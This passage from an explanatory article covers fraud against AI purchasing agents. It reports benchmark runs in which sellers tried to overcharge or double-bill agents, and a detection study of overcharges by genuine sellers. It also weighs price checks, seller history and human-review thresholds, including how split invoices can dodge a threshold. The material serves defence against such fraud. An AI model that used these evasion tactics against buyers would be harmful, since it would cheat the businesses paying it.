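The scoring also treats a small overcharge as a complete failure. In one task, a seller asked two agents to pay $0.001 again for a document. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid, spent $0.013 in all and failed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the document elsewhere for $0.010, spent $0.022 in all and passed. A client who cared only about the bill would prefer the first agent, at least until sellers learned that it pays twice and began to exploit this. The scored results come from one run of each task, with tiny budgets, so they don't show how the same models would handle a €2,100 invoice.

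### Fraud by genuine sellers

The sellers' tricks in that benchmark work because the sellers' identities are real. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) points out that a seller with the right web address and account can deliver a real service and still charge 30% above its own listed price. Such a seller rightly passes identity checks. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, which is also in the agent-payments business.

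Their benchmark has 20 types of fraud, and in six of them the seller is genuine. The payment sessions are synthetic, but the researchers based them on 1,647 services and 1,068 real settlements. They set their detectors to flag at most 10% of honest sessions in training. On new sessions, the detectors flagged 6.5% of the honest ones and did no better than chance on eight of the 20 fraud types, including four of the six with a genuine seller.

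The detectors caught 3% of simple overcharges, which were among the hardest frauds to spot. 14.6% of honest purchases also cost over 15% more than the quoted price, so a detector strict enough to catch a 30% overcharge would flag many honest sellers. By contrast, the detectors caught every repeat charge. Most types of fraud had only about 30 sessions, so each rate could be off by as much as 19 percentage points.

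Human review doesn't help much with payments this small. The median payment was $0.007, and Srivastava and Paul assume that a review costs $1, which is 143 times as much. Their estimate of the total cost includes reviews and the fraud that the detectors miss.

| Median payment | Cost as a share of the money spent |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 720% |
| $0.05 | 120% |
| $0.50 | 30% |
| $5.00 | 22% |

The cost of a review is an assumption, but at the median payment of $0.007, even a ten-cent review would make the detectors cost 1.3 times the payments they protect. A business that buys data at these prices can't review individual payments and would instead have to examine an agent's record after enough suspicious payments accumulate. For the three invoices, review costs are smaller relative to the payment. A €20 review of the €900 invoice costs about 2% of the payment.

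### Price checks, seller history and review

Comparing each charge with the agent's receipts and the seller's listed price requires fewer resources than the other proposed remedies. Ordinary software can make both comparisons before each payment, and they address the tricks behind 79% of the successful cheating in Chen and colleagues' tests. The receipts need a reference for each item because, without one, two purchases of the same paper can look exactly like one purchase charged twice.

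A price check will stop some honest purchases. If the firm's supplies varied in price as much as the services in Srivastava and Paul's data, a tolerance of 15% would flag about seven of every 50 honest purchases. If a quick look at each flagged purchase costs €5, a firm that makes 50 purchases a month would spend about €35 a month on these checks. A signed order that fixes the price before payment, like the one AP2 requires from merchants, makes the comparison more reliable but doesn't show that the price was good.

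Seller history could catch an overcharge that looks normal in a single purchase. Srivastava and Paul consider it the most promising signal their system doesn't yet use. A seller can slowly raise its price to one agent until the new price looks normal, but a record of what it advertises to everyone is much harder to shift. A small firm can't build that record alone because it requires data from many buyers. New sellers also have no history, and refusing them all would stop the firm from ever changing supplier. Srivastava and Paul haven't tested a detector that uses seller history, so its benefit is unknown.

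Human review makes sense above a threshold. Let *r* be the cost of a review, *p* the chance that a payment is bad and *d* the chance that the reviewer notices. A review of a payment of amount *a* is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *a* > *r*.

If a review costs €5, a payment has a 0.5% chance of being bad and the reviewer notices 80% of bad payments, the threshold is 5 ÷ (0.005 × 0.8) = €1,250. On those assumed figures, the bookkeeper would review the €2,100 invoice and skip the other two. If she approves nearly everything without looking and notices only 20% of bad payments, the threshold rises to €5,000 and none of the three is worth reviewing.

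A threshold on single payments also lets a dishonest seller avoid review by sending two bills for €1,200 instead of one for €2,400. The firm should apply the threshold to the running total for each payee over, say, a month. The bookkeeper will then have to review more bills from honest suppliers, especially those who bill every week.
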